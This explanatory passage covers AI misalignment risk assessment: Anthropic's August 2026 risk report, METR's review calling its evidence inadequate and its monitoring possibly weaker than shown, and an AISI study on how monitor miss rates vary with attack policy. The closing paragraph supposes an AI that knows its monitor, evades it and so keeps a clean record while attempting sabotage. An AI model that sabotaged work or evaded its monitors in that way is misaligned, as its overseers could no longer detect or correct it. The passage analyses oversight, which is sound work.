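Anthropic's August risk report used evidence of this kind to rate the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, notes that the previous rating was "very low".

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was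 weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but METR says Anthropic removed nothing and that METR's conclusions didn't change during the process. In March, reviewing an earlier Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". Part of its confidence came from the model's weeks of public use without a major incident.

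A clean record of that kind is only as reliable as the monitor that produced it. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers had produced the test attacks. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has attempted serious sabotage. If the monitor raises no alarm, that chance falls to about 0.02% with a miss rate of 0.2%, but only to about 2.5% with a miss rate of 23%. An AI that knew its monitor well could push the miss rate higher still while keeping a clean record.
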